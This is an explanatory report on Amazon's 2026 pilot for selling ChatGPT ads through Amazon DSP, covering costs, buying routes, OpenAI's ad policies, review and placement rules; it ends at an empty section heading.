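# Amazon's pilot for buying ads in ChatGPT

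## What Amazon announced and what each company does

On September 10, 2026, Amazon began a pilot that lets selected advertisers in the United States buy ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. They buy through Amazon DSP, Amazon's existing software for placing ads on its own and other companies' services. Amazon's staff set up the campaigns and adjust them as they run, while OpenAI's systems determine which ad appears, to whom and in which conversation. Amazon named one participating brand, Delta Vacations, which is the airline Delta's vacation-package business.

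ChatGPT had carried ads for seven months by then. OpenAI started testing them on February 9 with logged-in US adults who used either the free version or Go, a cheaper subscription, according to Rijo's *Amazon Ads gains a ChatGPT ad surface as Delta Vacations tests first* (2026). By the end of August, the business, which OpenAI calls ChatGPT Ads, had tens of thousands of advertisers and annualized revenue of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Since May, advertisers had been able to buy the ads through other partners or through OpenAI's own tool, Ads Manager, which it introduced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). Amazon mostly added another way to buy them.

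Amazon is still a large addition, since it runs the third-largest digital advertising platform and took in nearly $70 billion from ads in 2025, according to the trade publication Marketing Dive. Chris Conetta, who directs omnichannel supply at Amazon DSP, called conversational ads the "fastest growing engagement opportunity" for brands. This is best read as a sales pitch, because Conetta gave no growth figure and Amazon now makes some of its money by selling such ads.

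Delta Vacations is a telling first customer because it does not sell goods on Amazon. Marketing Dive suggests that the pilot could appeal particularly to such companies, which advertisers call "nonendemic". Rijo also cites data from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that travel was among the fastest-growing categories of ChatGPT advertising over the summer. At the launch, when it was too early for results, Delta Vacations president Katrin Koenig spoke about the opportunities the company hoped to create.

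### The vocabulary of buying ads

*Inventory* is the ad space a company has to sell, such as room on a newspaper page or time between scenes on a streaming service. ChatGPT's inventory is the space beneath its answers.

A *demand-side platform*, or DSP, is software that buys ad space from many sellers on behalf of advertisers, who are the demand side of the market. The advertiser supplies a budget, a target audience and the ad, and the software buys space for it, usually by bidding in automated auctions. Without a DSP, the advertiser would need a separate arrangement with each website, app and streaming service.

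Many advertisers, or the agencies they hire, operate a DSP themselves. Under a *managed service*, the platform's staff operate it for them. During the pilot, Amazon sells ChatGPT ads only as a managed service, so advertisers cannot log in to Amazon DSP and buy them on their own.

The remaining terms are measures. An *impression* is one showing of an ad. The *click-through rate* is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. *CPM*, from "cost per mille", is the cost of a thousand impressions, and *CPC* is the cost of one click. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an advertiser spends $5,000 and gets 200,000 impressions and 1,000 clicks. Its CPM is $25, its click-through rate is 0.5% and its CPC is $5. A single equation ties the three together:

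CPM = 1,000 × click-through rate × CPC

If the CPM stays at $25 and only half as many people click, each click costs $10.

Advertisers in the pilot can pay per thousand impressions or per click, and the choice determines who bears the risk that nobody clicks. An advertiser paying by impressions owes the money anyway, while OpenAI earns nothing for the space if the advertiser is paying by the click.

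### One campaign from the brief to the screen

For example, a travel company admitted to the pilot that wants to sell beach holidays for January would first send Amazon a brief with its budget, text, images and intended audience. Brinsa observes in *Amazon Owns the Buyer, OpenAI Owns the Moment* (2026), a commentary published the day after the launch, that this looks to the advertiser like any other extension of an Amazon campaign.

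Amazon's staff then build the campaign, recommend settings, and prepare it for purchase by CPC or CPM. A retailer with a long catalogue can also use *product feed ads*, which software generates from the retailer's product list, so no one has to write a separate ad for each item.

Amazon then passes the campaign to OpenAI, which is the least documented step. Neither company has publicly explained how the settings Amazon's staff choose are translated into instructions for OpenAI's ad system, as Brinsa also points out. The travel company may ask Amazon for "families planning a winter trip" without knowing what form that request takes in OpenAI's system, or whether all of it gets there.

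Some days later, a person with a free account asks ChatGPT where it is warm in January. ChatGPT answers, and OpenAI's system decides whether the conversation should carry an ad. If so, it picks the best-fitting ad through an auction that weighs relevance as well as price. Amazon's staff take no part in that choice. An Amazon spokesperson told Marketing Dive that OpenAI controls all delivery decisions through its own systems. The website AskFuzz, summarizing a CNBC report, also cites a spokesperson as saying that Amazon builds and runs campaigns while OpenAI's system handles how and when the ads appear. Both accounts come from Amazon, so they are not independent, but Amazon would have little reason to understate its control over what it sells.

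If the travel company wins, its ad appears below the answer with text, an image and a label marking it as sponsored. The ad does not change the answer, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Clicking the ad takes the person to the travel company's website.

The advertiser then receives total impressions and clicks, along with CPM, CPC and the cost per result. These figures are aggregates, so they contain no record of a particular person or conversation. Marketing Dive does not list click-through rate among the measures, but advertisers can calculate it by dividing clicks by impressions. Amazon's staff can use the totals to improve the campaign, for instance by replacing a weak image or moving money to a better ad.

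"Optimize" therefore has a narrower meaning here than it often has in a DSP. In a typical automated sale, the DSP receives a description of each free slot and determines whether to bid and how much. In the ChatGPT pilot, Amazon's staff can change what goes into OpenAI's system and read the totals that come out, but they cannot intervene in how it matches ads to conversations.

The ChatGPT pilot is narrower than Amazon's deal with the audio service Spotify. The pilot started in one country, for selected buyers, with measurement limited to a short list of totals. The Spotify deal covered nine countries from the first day. Amazon Ads (2025) promised to combine Amazon's shopping, streaming and browsing signals with Spotify's audience of 696 million monthly users, and to offer measurement that includes attribution, which credits a sale to the ad that led to it.

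This division of work can make it hard for an advertiser to find out why an ad underperformed. Suppose the holiday ad gets a tenth of the impressions the travel company expected. The bid may have been too low or the ad too vague. Amazon's staff may have chosen poor settings, or OpenAI's system may have found few conversations that suited the ad. Brinsa doubts that Amazon sees enough delivery data to tell these causes apart without waiting for OpenAI, and expects agencies to want a clear map of responsibilities before they commit serious money. That seems right, because the advertiser deals with Amazon but may need an explanation that OpenAI holds, and nothing public obliges either company to provide it.

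### What remains undisclosed

The published terms are enough to describe the pilot but not to budget for it.

| Matter | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Selected US advertisers, among them Delta Vacations | How many there are and how Amazon chose them |
| Ads | Labelled text and image units below answers; product feed ads | Which of these Delta Vacations uses |
| Price | CPC or CPM | The minimum spend and Amazon's fee |
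| Reports | Totals for impressions and clicks; CPM, CPC and cost per result | What counts as a "result" |
| Duration | Start on September 10, 2026 | The end date |
| Amazon's data | Amazon has shopping, browsing and streaming signals | Whether and how they affect ads in ChatGPT |

The missing fee matters because a platform can charge for a managed service separately or include the charge in the price of the ads. Until an advertiser knows which Amazon does, a $25 CPM from Amazon may not mean the same total cost as a $25 CPM from OpenAI.

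Amazon's announcement repeated a general description of its technology, which draws on trillions of signals about what people browse, buy and watch, Rijo reports. It did not explicitly say that any of these signals reach ChatGPT. Koenig, however, said that Delta Vacations could use "deep consumer insights to inform how and when" it appears there. This seems to conflict with the statement that OpenAI alone controls delivery, because if OpenAI decides when an ad appears, it is unclear what Amazon's insights would inform.

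Several explanations would reconcile the two statements, and Brinsa raises most of them as questions. Amazon might use its signals to build audiences before anything goes to OpenAI. The signals might shape a campaign's targeting choices or its *context hints*, which are an advertiser's descriptions of conversations where its ad may be relevant. Or Amazon's staff might only use the signals to advise advertisers. For example, a planner who knows that shoppers buy swimwear in November might suggest starting a holiday campaign then. With this last use, no data about any individual would need to leave Amazon. Neither company has described directly matching Amazon's customer records to ChatGPT's users, which would have very different implications for privacy and advertising. Koenig's sentence is consistent with both limited and extensive uses of the signals, so it alone is not a good reason for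 an advertiser to pay extra for the extensive ones.

### What "Amazon DSP" refers to

Amazon DSP may be hard to find in Amazon's menus because the company has repeatedly reorganized its ad-buying tools. Until November 2025, the two main tools were Amazon DSP and the Ads Console, which advertisers used chiefly for ads in Amazon's store. That month, Amazon combined them into a single tool called Campaign Manager, as MediaPost's *Amazon Reboots Ads System, Agents For Advertising* describes.

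At the same conference, Amazon introduced Ads Agent, an AI assistant for planning, launching and adjusting campaigns. Amazon Ads' *Boost advertising efficiency with Ads Agent* (2025) lists choosing audience segments and pacing campaigns (controlling how fast each one spends its budget) among the tasks the agent takes over. According to Amazon Ads, a later version let advertisers in a beta test state their aims in plain language and approve the proposed changes before they took effect.

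In late September 2026, a few weeks into the pilot, Amazon began another round of renaming and merging, which involves the names Amazon Ads Agent and DVA+. The assistant was already called Amazon Ads Agent before the change, so the name may refer to different things in pages from the spring and autumn.

The launch coverage of the ChatGPT pilot predates this round and uses the name "Amazon DSP" throughout, although Amazon had folded the separate DSP tool into Campaign Manager ten months earlier. For the pilot, it is safest to read "Amazon DSP" as the buying service itself, meaning the software and seller agreements Amazon uses to place ads on its own and other companies' services, whatever its current menu heading. Pilot advertisers can mostly ignore the question because Amazon's staff operate the tool for them. The managed service Amazon announced consists of help from those staff, and the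 published terms do not include the Ads Agent assistant.

### The pilot after its launch

The detailed accounts of the pilot date from September 10 and 11, when it had barely begun. They name only one brand and give no click-through rate or sales figures. The pilot began with "selected US advertisers," but by December 2026 Amazon may have admitted more or changed the terms. Advertisers who want to join can ask Amazon for the current conditions.

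Amazon's pilot is easy to confuse with ChatGPT Ads, which is OpenAI's whole advertising business. Rijo at one point gives "ChatGPT Ads" as Amazon's name for the pilot, but most ChatGPT Ads customers had arrived before Amazon did. The pilot also began only in the US, while OpenAI was selling ads in many other countries. OpenAI announced that it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August 11, and at the end of that month it opened direct purchase across India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. A British hotel chain could therefore advertise in ChatGPT at home in September, but not through Amazon.

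## Choosing between Amazon and the other ways to buy

An advertiser that Amazon has not admitted to its pilot can still buy ads in ChatGPT through OpenAI's Ads Manager tool, an advertising agency, or one of the software companies that OpenAI calls technology partners. Ads bought through Amazon or any of these other routes appear in the same space below ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI's system picks which ones to show. The routes differ in who does the work, what it costs to start, and how much the advertiser can see and change.

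### How the routes opened

At first only large advertisers could take part. When the test began in February 2026, OpenAI required a minimum commitment of $200,000 to $250,000, Rijo reports. Agencies bought early placements for their clients. The agency Omnicom secured space for more than 30 companies in fields from cars to fast food, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Begins Testing ChatGPT Ads With Omnicom, WPP, Others*. By mid-April the minimum had fallen to $50,000.

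OpenAI removed the minimum in early May, when it opened a test version of Ads Manager to US businesses of all sizes, according to Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S.* The change mattered most to smaller companies that can't afford to pay a big agency to buy their ads, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

On May 5 OpenAI also named its advertising partners. The agency groups were Dentsu, Omnicom, Publicis and WPP, and the technology partners included Adobe, Criteo, Kargo, Pacvue and StackAdapt. The partners help with budgets, bids and the ads themselves, while OpenAI controls delivery. Amazon adopted nearly the same division of work four months later. StackAdapt began offering ChatGPT ads alongside other automated buying on May 5, according to PPC Land's *StackAdapt joins ChatGPT ad pilot* (2026), so Amazon was not the first to do so.

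Ads Manager then spread quickly. In June it served advertisers in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By July, OpenAI's *Ads Manager Availability* also listed the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. The much larger expansion followed on August 31. In October, advertisers in 63 countries could buy the ads, according to *Ads in ChatGPT* (Torossian, 2026). The tool was still in beta that month, and OpenAI was warning users that delivery and spending could fluctuate as it changed its systems.

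At the end of August OpenAI counted more than 50 technology and measurement partners, but some of them only measure results, so advertisers can't buy through all of them. Adform joined in September with a managed service for European buyers (Rijo, 2026, *Adform gains ChatGPT Ads access for clients as OpenAI enters Europe*). Magnite and PubMatic, which connect ad buyers with publishers, followed by early November (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels*). Advertisers set spending limits, place bids and upload ads in either company's software.

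Outside the US, some advertisers can also buy from a reseller. On November 12 OpenAI gave Aleph exclusive rights to resell its ads in 44 markets, where Aleph offers local contracts and billing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Aleph Exclusive ChatGPT Ads Reseller in 44 Markets* (2026) notes that the deal did not add any countries where users see ads. A company in one of the 44 markets may therefore be able to sign a contract at home for ads that run only abroad.

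### The routes compared

The table covers the four main ways to buy. The partner columns describe broad groups, so a particular agency or software company may offer more than the table shows.

| | Amazon's managed service | OpenAI's Ads Manager | Agency groups | Technology partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Selected US advertisers | Businesses in supported countries and permitted categories | The agencies' clients | The partners' customers |
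| Who does the work | Amazon's staff | The advertiser | The agency's staff | The advertiser or the partner's staff |
| Entry cost | Not disclosed for the pilot | No minimum | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Fees beyond the ads | Not disclosed for the pilot | None listed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Controls | Requests to Amazon's staff | Budgets, bids, pacing, ads and some targeting | Requests to the agency | Budgets, bids and ads |
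| Reports | Total impressions and clicks; CPM, CPC and cost per result | Impressions, clicks and spend for each campaign and ad; conversions with tracking | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Ads Manager gives the advertiser the most direct control. According to OpenAI's *Ads Manager Beta Overview*, users can upload campaigns in bulk, export results as spreadsheets and see a log of changes to the account. If results suddenly dropped, a company could check the log for its own edits before looking for a cause in OpenAI's system. An advertiser in Amazon's pilot would have to ask Amazon what its staff had changed.

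Advertisers who use Ads Manager can also get some help from OpenAI. Its sales team supports larger advertisers, and Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Account Manager* that by October its account managers were contacting advertisers to offer help. It is unclear how much time they give a typical account.

### Amazon's usual terms

Amazon's general terms for managed campaigns set a typical minimum spend of $50,000 in the United States, according to Amazon Ads' *FAQ*, and a company page from November gives the same figure. Audio ads typically require only $25,000, so the minimum already varies with the kind of ad.

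The usual fee is a percentage of the *media cost*, the price of the ad space. According to its pricing guide, Amazon Ads bills the managed-service fee as part of the "tech fee" for using its software. Advertisers learn the tech-fee rate when they set up a campaign. Optional services, such as Amazon's ready-made audiences, can cost extra. Amazon also sells some campaigns at a fixed CPM, which advertisers can negotiate with Amazon in advance.

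If the usual percentage fee applied, the calculation would be simple:

total cost = media cost × (1 + fee rate)

At a hypothetical fee of 10% of ad spend, a $25 CPM would cost the advertiser $27.50, and a total budget of $50,000 would buy about $45,500 of ads. The remaining $4,500 or so would pay for Amazon's work, and the advertiser could compare that with the cost of having an employee run the same campaign in Ads Manager.

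The real rate might be much lower. *Meta named a future that never came* (Rijo, 2026) mentions a reported fee of 1 to 2% for Amazon Ads Agent, the platform that absorbed Amazon DSP in September, but it is unclear whether this includes campaign management by Amazon's staff. Digiday has also reported that Amazon discounts its DSP fees on other companies' ad space. That seems to include ChatGPT's, though nobody has reported such a discount for the pilot.

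Amazon has not said whether the $50,000 minimum or the usual fees apply to the ChatGPT pilot. It assured existing customers that their pricing would carry over after the September renaming, but their old contracts may not include a price for ChatGPT ads. Amazon could waive its fee to attract early advertisers, or it could admit only those with large budgets.

Before signing, it is therefore worth getting written confirmation of the minimum spend, the fee rate, and whether the CPM and CPC in Amazon's reports include the fee. If they don't, a campaign bought through Amazon will look cheaper than it is when compared with one bought in Ads Manager. To comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act, Amazon offers reports that itemize advertisers' costs and fees, but these cover only ads shown in EU countries, so they exclude the US pilot.

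### What Amazon adds

The best reason to buy through Amazon is convenience. A company that already buys streaming, display and audio ads there could add ChatGPT without finding another supplier. The same people could plan all of the ads for an event such as a holiday sale, and shift money between channels during it.

Comparing those channels would be harder. Amazon Ads' *Amazon DSP*, a page from before the renaming, lists the measures in standard DSP reports, including how many people saw an ad, how often they saw it and how many buyers were new to the brand. None of these is on the published list for the ChatGPT pilot. Amazon's team might be able to move $10,000 from streaming TV to ChatGPT in an afternoon without knowing which brought in more new customers.

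Amazon also aims its managed service at companies that want advice or have little experience with automated ad buying, but a $50,000 minimum would exclude many of the companies that need this help most. Amazon's staff are also fairly new to this kind of ad. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, OpenAI publishes no performance benchmarks by industry or campaign type, so advisers have no public standard for judging a client's results. Over time, Amazon's staff could learn a great deal from running several pilot campaigns at once, which a single advertiser cannot do.

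A company that does not sell on Amazon, such as a hotel chain, cannot reach any ChatGPT users through Amazon that it could not reach by buying from OpenAI directly. Marketing Dive is probably right that the pilot could appeal to such companies, but they could already use Amazon DSP, and Ads Manager does not require them to sell on Amazon either. Amazon's shopping and streaming data might still give them a reason to choose Amazon, but its role in the pilot is unconfirmed.

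The drawback of buying through Amazon is that it adds an intermediary. Questions about delivery have to pass through Amazon to OpenAI and back, which is the accountability gap that Brinsa describes. Amazon's own ad products are also changing. In late October, *Amazon calls its ad platform an agent* (Rijo, 2026) quoted Destaney Wishon, who runs an agency specializing in Amazon advertising, as "still not 100% clear" about how the renamed products fit together. Pilot advertisers can have Amazon's staff operate the software, but a company that chose Amazon because its own employees know the software may find that they have to relearn parts of it.

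Because OpenAI controls delivery on every route, Amazon would have to justify any fee with clearer ads, more sensible bids or quicker responses to weak results. At a 10% fee, its campaign would need about 10% more bookings from the same media spending to match the cost per booking in Ads Manager, before counting the labor it saves the advertiser. An advertiser could test this by running similar ads through both routes in different parts of the country, so the two campaigns don't bid against each other. Ads Manager allows targeting by location, but Amazon has not said whether pilot advertisers can ask for it.

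### Three advertisers

Amazon's pilot is a good fit, for example, for a US travel company that already pays Amazon to run its streaming and display ads. The company's account team at Amazon already knows its busy seasons and has its images, so trying ChatGPT ads would take little extra work.

That answer depends on the terms. If Amazon asked for $50,000 and the company wanted to risk only $10,000 on an unfamiliar kind of ad, Ads Manager would be the better place to start. It would also be better if the company runs its Amazon campaigns itself, because its employees already know how to set bids and compare ads, and the managed service would take those decisions away from them, possibly for a fee. If Amazon turned it down, the company could start in Ads Manager and apply again later, with its own results to compare with Amazon's offer.

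A small shop with $2,000 should use Ads Manager. Amazon's typical minimum is 25 times that budget, and even a modest agency fee of $500 would take a quarter of it. In October, OpenAI was offering new advertisers a $500 credit after they spent $500, according to OpenAI's *Advertise in ChatGPT*. If the offer still stands, the shop's $2,000 could buy $2,500 of ads.

The owner would have to write the ads, choose a bid and check the results, but the tools for this are improving. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced AI tools for making ads and a connection to Shopify, the software many small shops use to sell online. Small businesses also seem to be a priority for OpenAI. Its executives have talked about courting car washes and dry cleaners, according to Gehan's *OpenAI Targets Smaller Advertisers With New ChatGPT Ads*.

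A larger budget alone would not be enough reason for the shop to buy through Amazon. The shop would have more reason to pay for help if nobody there had an hour or two a week to manage the campaign. If the shop sells something OpenAI does not accept ads for, buying the ads another way is unlikely to help, because they would still have to go through OpenAI's system. Selling on Amazon would not help either, because Amazon's self-service ads for sellers, which have no minimum spend, do not appear in ChatGPT.

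The third advertiser is a large brand that needs its own conversion data. It wants to connect the purchases and sign-ups in its records with the ads that preceded them, which click totals can't do. This suggests using an Ads Manager account, whether the brand's employees or its agency run the campaigns. According to OpenAI's *Set up measurement partner integrations*, a company needs an active Ads Manager account and its access keys to send conversion data through a measurement partner. The brand should hold the account in its own name and give the agency access, so that it can keep its campaign history and data connections if it changes agencies.

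Amazon has not said whether advertisers in its pilot can connect their own conversion data. If it confirmed in writing that they can, and that they would see results for each campaign, the pilot would become a reasonable choice, particularly for brands that already spend heavily with Amazon.

The answer could also change if most of the brand's sales are made in Amazon's store. Amazon has detailed records of those purchases, which would not be recorded on the brand's own website, so Amazon would be best placed to link a ChatGPT ad to a sale. The pilot's published terms do not include linking ads to sales, so the brand should ask for this service before committing its budget.

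## Preparing an ad and how OpenAI decides whether to show it

Neither company has announced an exemption from OpenAI's ad rules for advertisers who buy through Amazon, so the advertiser has to sell something OpenAI accepts, and its ad and web page have to pass review. Even then, the ad appears only if OpenAI's system finds a suitable conversation and ranks the ad above competing ads.

### What OpenAI accepts

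OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), in the version of November 20, sort products and services into three groups.

| Status | Main categories | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Household and consumer goods, local services, travel and entertainment, digital products, education | The ad must meet general standards |
| Restricted | Healthcare and financial services | OpenAI approves US advertisers case by case; it generally prohibits these ads elsewhere |
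| Restricted | Legal services | Licensed professionals in the US only; OpenAI may ask for proof |
| Banned | Gambling, alcohol, tobacco, recreational drugs, dating and adult services, politics, government notices, individual job and housing listings | A few narrow exceptions, such as hotel stays at casino resorts |

OpenAI allows travel ads, but a travel company may also sell things that are restricted or banned. Insurance is on the restricted list, so an ad for travel insurance would probably need approval even if an ad for the trip did not. An ad may mention a drink by the pool, but a wine-tasting tour could fall under the ban on activities focused on alcohol. OpenAI also refuses ads from government-affiliated bodies, which seems to exclude many official tourist boards, although private hotels in the same destinations could advertise.

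The rules apply to both the ad and its *landing page*, the web page that opens when someone clicks the ad. OpenAI gives the example of a food delivery ad that leads to alcohol delivery. Similarly, an ad for hotel rooms could fail because its landing page promotes free casino chips.

Every ad must also be truthful about prices and results, avoid offensive or discriminatory content, and look clearly different from ChatGPT itself. An ad written as though ChatGPT were recommending the hotel could break the last rule.

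Meeting all of these standards doesn't guarantee acceptance. Since September, the policies have stated that OpenAI may decline ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. For instance, OpenAI might refuse an ad for an AI travel planner, even if it's in an allowed category, because the product competes with ChatGPT.

Amazon may have to screen advertisers too. OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* (2026) require intermediaries to check that each advertiser legally exists, holds any necessary licenses and is not under sanctions. The terms define an intermediary to include a "demand partner", which seems to fit Amazon, but Amazon and OpenAI may have a separate contract. Under the standard terms, OpenAI can reject an advertiser that the intermediary has approved.

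### Writing the ad

A standard ad consists of the advertiser's name and logo, a title, a short text, an image and a link. The title can have 3 to 50 characters and the text up to 100, according to OpenAI's *Ads*, a technical guide. That is room for about two short sentences. A travel company might write:

- Title: "A week in Cancún, flights and hotel included" (44 characters)
- Text: "Leave from Minneapolis any Saturday in January. Kids under 12 stay free." (72 characters)

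This follows the advice in OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* (2026) to describe a practical benefit, explain who the offer is for, and use the text to add something new to the title. A slogan such as "Paradise is calling" would use up a third of the title without making clear to the reader, or to OpenAI's system, what is for sale. The link should go to the Cancún packages instead of the company's homepage, and the page has to show that children stay free.

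OpenAI also recommends writing several different ads for each offer. The travel company could write one about the direct flight, one about the children's pool and one about the price. OpenAI's system uses an ad's wording to determine where it fits, so each of these ads creates another possible match, while three rearrangements of the same sentence would add much less.

Since October 26, advertisers using Ads Manager have also been able to test ads with four to six square images. All the images link to the same page, so a travel company, for example, can't link each one to a different resort. Neither company has confirmed that this format is available in Amazon's pilot.

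OpenAI also offers AI tools that can rewrite, translate or assemble ads, and adapt them to a user's conversation. Depending on the campaign's settings, the tools may apply changes without the advertiser's approval. Under OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), the advertiser is still responsible for every claim in the resulting ad. OpenAI may turn on some optional tools by default, so an advertiser in the pilot, especially one whose prices have conditions, should ask Amazon which tools are active.

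### Context hints

Advertisers organize their ads into *ad groups*, each built around one product or customer need, and can write context hints for each group. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* compares "running shoes" with "cushioned everyday running shoes for beginners training for their first 5K". The longer hint is better because it describes the customer and the occasion as well as the product.

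For the Cancún package, "beach vacation" would add almost nothing to the ad. "Direct winter trips for Midwestern families with young children" would give the system more useful information. A honeymoon package should go in a separate ad group because its customers need different ads and probably a different landing page.

A context hint only informs OpenAI's estimate of an ad's relevance. In search advertising, by contrast, an advertiser can bid on a keyword phrase such as "Cancún hotels" and expect its ad to compete when someone types it. An ad with a context hint may appear in a conversation that contains none of the hint's words, or fail to appear in one that contains them all.

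### Ads made from a catalogue

To run product feed ads, a retailer uploads a *feed*, a file with one row per product listing its name, description, price, stock status, image and web address. The retailer then chooses which products to advertise and creates an ad template with blanks for those details.

OpenAI's *Product Feeds* gives an example with two products from one brand. A filter for products costing $100 or less selects an $89 trail shoe and leaves out a $149 jacket. When OpenAI's system chooses the shoe for a conversation, it fills the template with the shoe's name, description and price, and takes the image and link from the same row.

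Products in the file expire after two weeks unless the retailer uploads them again, according to OpenAI's *Create Campaigns from Product Feeds*, so OpenAI recommends automatic updates. If a shoe sells out, the retailer can mark it as out of stock, and its ads stop once the change has gone through.

OpenAI says feed ads are among its strongest performers, but there is little published evidence for this. A June email to advertisers, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Gains Upload Product Feeds For Ad Creation* (2026), gave one brand as an example to support the claim. Retailers that use feeds may also have better-known products or more experienced staff, which would improve their results in any format.

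Feeds don't suit vacation packages well because the price of a package depends on the dates, the departure city and the number of travelers, whereas a shoe usually has one price. New feed campaigns can also target locations only by country, so a company could not limit ads for its Minneapolis departures to people in Minnesota. OpenAI is running a limited test of a separate feed for hotels. Amazon offers feed ads in its pilot but hasn't explained whether they work for travel companies, so a company like Delta Vacations may do better with ordinary ads for its main destinations.

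### How OpenAI reviews an ad

When a company signs up for Ads Manager, OpenAI first checks whether it is a legitimate business and looks for signs of fraud. OpenAI has not said whether it repeats this check for companies that come through Amazon or relies partly on Amazon's screening.

The next review covers the title, text, images and landing page. Software, including large language models like the one behind ChatGPT, does most of this work and passes some uncertain or serious cases to people. Reviews usually take a few minutes, according to OpenAI's *Overview* of its advertising software. Ads for financial services and other restricted products may take longer because they can require extra verification or manual review.

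The ad can't run if OpenAI's software can't open the landing page. Many sites block OpenAI's automated visitors to keep AI companies from copying their content. The travel company's marketing team may not know that its own site does this, because the web team may have set up the block years earlier. The marketing team should check before the campaign starts.

In the last review, OpenAI checks whether an approved ad suits the particular conversation. The Cancún ad can pass the first two reviews and still be ineligible for a conversation about a hurricane. OpenAI also monitors ads after approving them, partly through user reports, and can limit or remove an ad later.

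### How OpenAI chooses among ads

Besides free and Go users, some people who aren't logged in can now see ads. OpenAI does not show them to subscribers on its more expensive plans or to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. Free users can choose a version without ads in exchange for lower usage limits. Ads do not appear in Temporary Chats, which don't use or update ChatGPT's memory.

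For everyone else, OpenAI's system compares the current conversation with each ad's title, text, landing page, context hints and targeting settings. It can also use general information such as the person's location and language. If the person has ad personalization turned on, the system may also use past chats, ChatGPT's saved memories, and the ads the person has clicked or hidden.

Suppose someone asks what to pack for a week away in January. That question alone gives little basis for choosing the Cancún ad over one for ski jackets, but with personalization, a conversation from the previous week about Mexican beaches could make the Cancún ad the better match.

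OpenAI has not published how much weight it gives to relevance and to advertisers' bids when it ranks eligible ads. A higher bid may therefore help a relevant ad but not be enough to get an irrelevant one shown, and an advertiser can't calculate in advance how much more it would have to bid to make up for a vague title.

Advertisers who use Ads Manager can also influence who sees their ads with *custom audiences*, which are lists of customers or prospects identified by email address, phone number or advertising ID. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, an advertiser can show a campaign only to people on the list, exclude them from it, or change the maximum bid for them to anywhere from a tenth of the usual amount to ten times as much.

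An advertiser can target the people on a list, or change bids for them, only if OpenAI can match at least 25,000 of them to its users. Advertisers can use lists with fewer matches only to exclude people. A travel company with 8,000 January bookings could stop advertising January trips to those customers, but could not use the same list to target them with ads for a summer trip.

### Conversations without ads

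OpenAI keeps ads out of two kinds of conversation. One is *brand-unsafe contexts*, which are conversations an advertiser would not want to appear beside. These include conversations about terrorism, weapons, pornography, fraud, political campaigning or gambling, and conversations centered on disasters or wars.

*Sensitive user contexts* depend on the person's situation. They include grief, loneliness, a serious health condition, unstable housing, serious financial hardship, urgent legal trouble and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The subject itself may be harmless, such as a request for cheap motels from someone planning to drive across Arizona, but a person who makes the same request after an eviction may be in a crisis.

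A list of forbidden words could not separate those two requests. OpenAI's system is supposed to consider what the conversation is about, whether a sensitive subject is central to it, and whether the person has disclosed a sensitive situation. A passing reference to a sensitive subject does not necessarily rule out an ad. For example, if someone planning a beach trip mentions that the hotel used to have a casino, the conversation is still about the beach trip. Calling a request fictional or educational does not automatically make it suitable for ads.

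These judgments became more important in April 2026, when OpenAI stopped excluding all conversations about medical, legal and financial advice from ads by default. Ads can now appear in many ordinary conversations, such as one about how to read a rental-car contract, but the system has to distinguish routine questions from distressing ones on these topics.

Some advertisers need more specific exclusions than OpenAI's general rules provide. For example, an airline may not want its vacation ads to appear while someone is complaining about a canceled flight, which is neither a disaster nor a personal crisis. Only advertisers who qualify can set their own placement rules, using an OpenAI tool called Negative Phrases. Amazon has not said whether pilot advertisers can use it.

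### Whether Amazon's data affects delivery

Katrin Koenig's remark that consumer insights inform "how and when" Delta Vacations appears in ChatGPT and Amazon's statement that OpenAI controls all delivery decisions could both be true. Amazon's statement doesn't specify what information OpenAI's system uses to make those decisions, and OpenAI's tools already let advertisers supply some of it through their ads, hints and customer lists.

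If Amazon's staff use their data only to give advice, "how" could refer to the wording and images of the ads, and "when" to the weeks the campaign runs. If the insights also shape the context hints, OpenAI would receive a few phrases but no information about individual shoppers.

Customer lists would affect ad delivery more directly. Delta Vacations could upload a list of past customers and bid more to show them ads. Koenig did not say whose insights the company was using, so the remark might refer partly to Delta's own records.

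OpenAI's standard terms make it less likely that a list of Amazon's shoppers could be used, but they don't rule it out. They require the data to be *first-party*, meaning that whoever provides it did not get it from an outside data supplier. Another company may format or match the list but may not add outside data. A list of people who recently bought suitcases on Amazon would seem to break this rule if Delta Vacations is OpenAI's customer, but if Amazon is the customer, it could argue that the list is its own. The terms also allow for separate agreements, and the current version dates from November 10, two months after the pilot began.

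At most, Amazon might send OpenAI information about individual people as ads are being chosen. Neither company has described doing this, although Amazon usually promotes such arrangements, as Amazon Ads did with Spotify. When it announced a deal with Disney in June 2025, Amazon Ads (2025) told advertisers they could use insights from both companies to reach relevant audiences. A similar promise about ChatGPT would have helped Amazon sell ads, so its absence is some evidence that Amazon could not make one.

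PPC Land (2026) reported that OpenAI's US privacy policy of April 30 disclosed that the company receives purchase data from advertisers. OpenAI's *Conversion Terms* let it use advertisers' conversion data to create custom audiences for them and to improve how it delivers its services. A booking on Delta Vacations' website could therefore influence later ads if Delta Vacations shares it with OpenAI. This does not show that Amazon shares its shoppers' purchases with OpenAI.

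Amazon most likely uses its data to shape its advice and perhaps the campaign settings. The pilot contract could show whether this is right if it specifies what data Amazon sends to OpenAI, and so could a record of the audiences attached to a campaign and who supplied each one. An advertiser can also ask Amazon to run the same ad at the same bid with and without Amazon's audience data. If the results don't differ, the advertiser has little reason to pay extra for the data.

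### One vacation ad in four conversations

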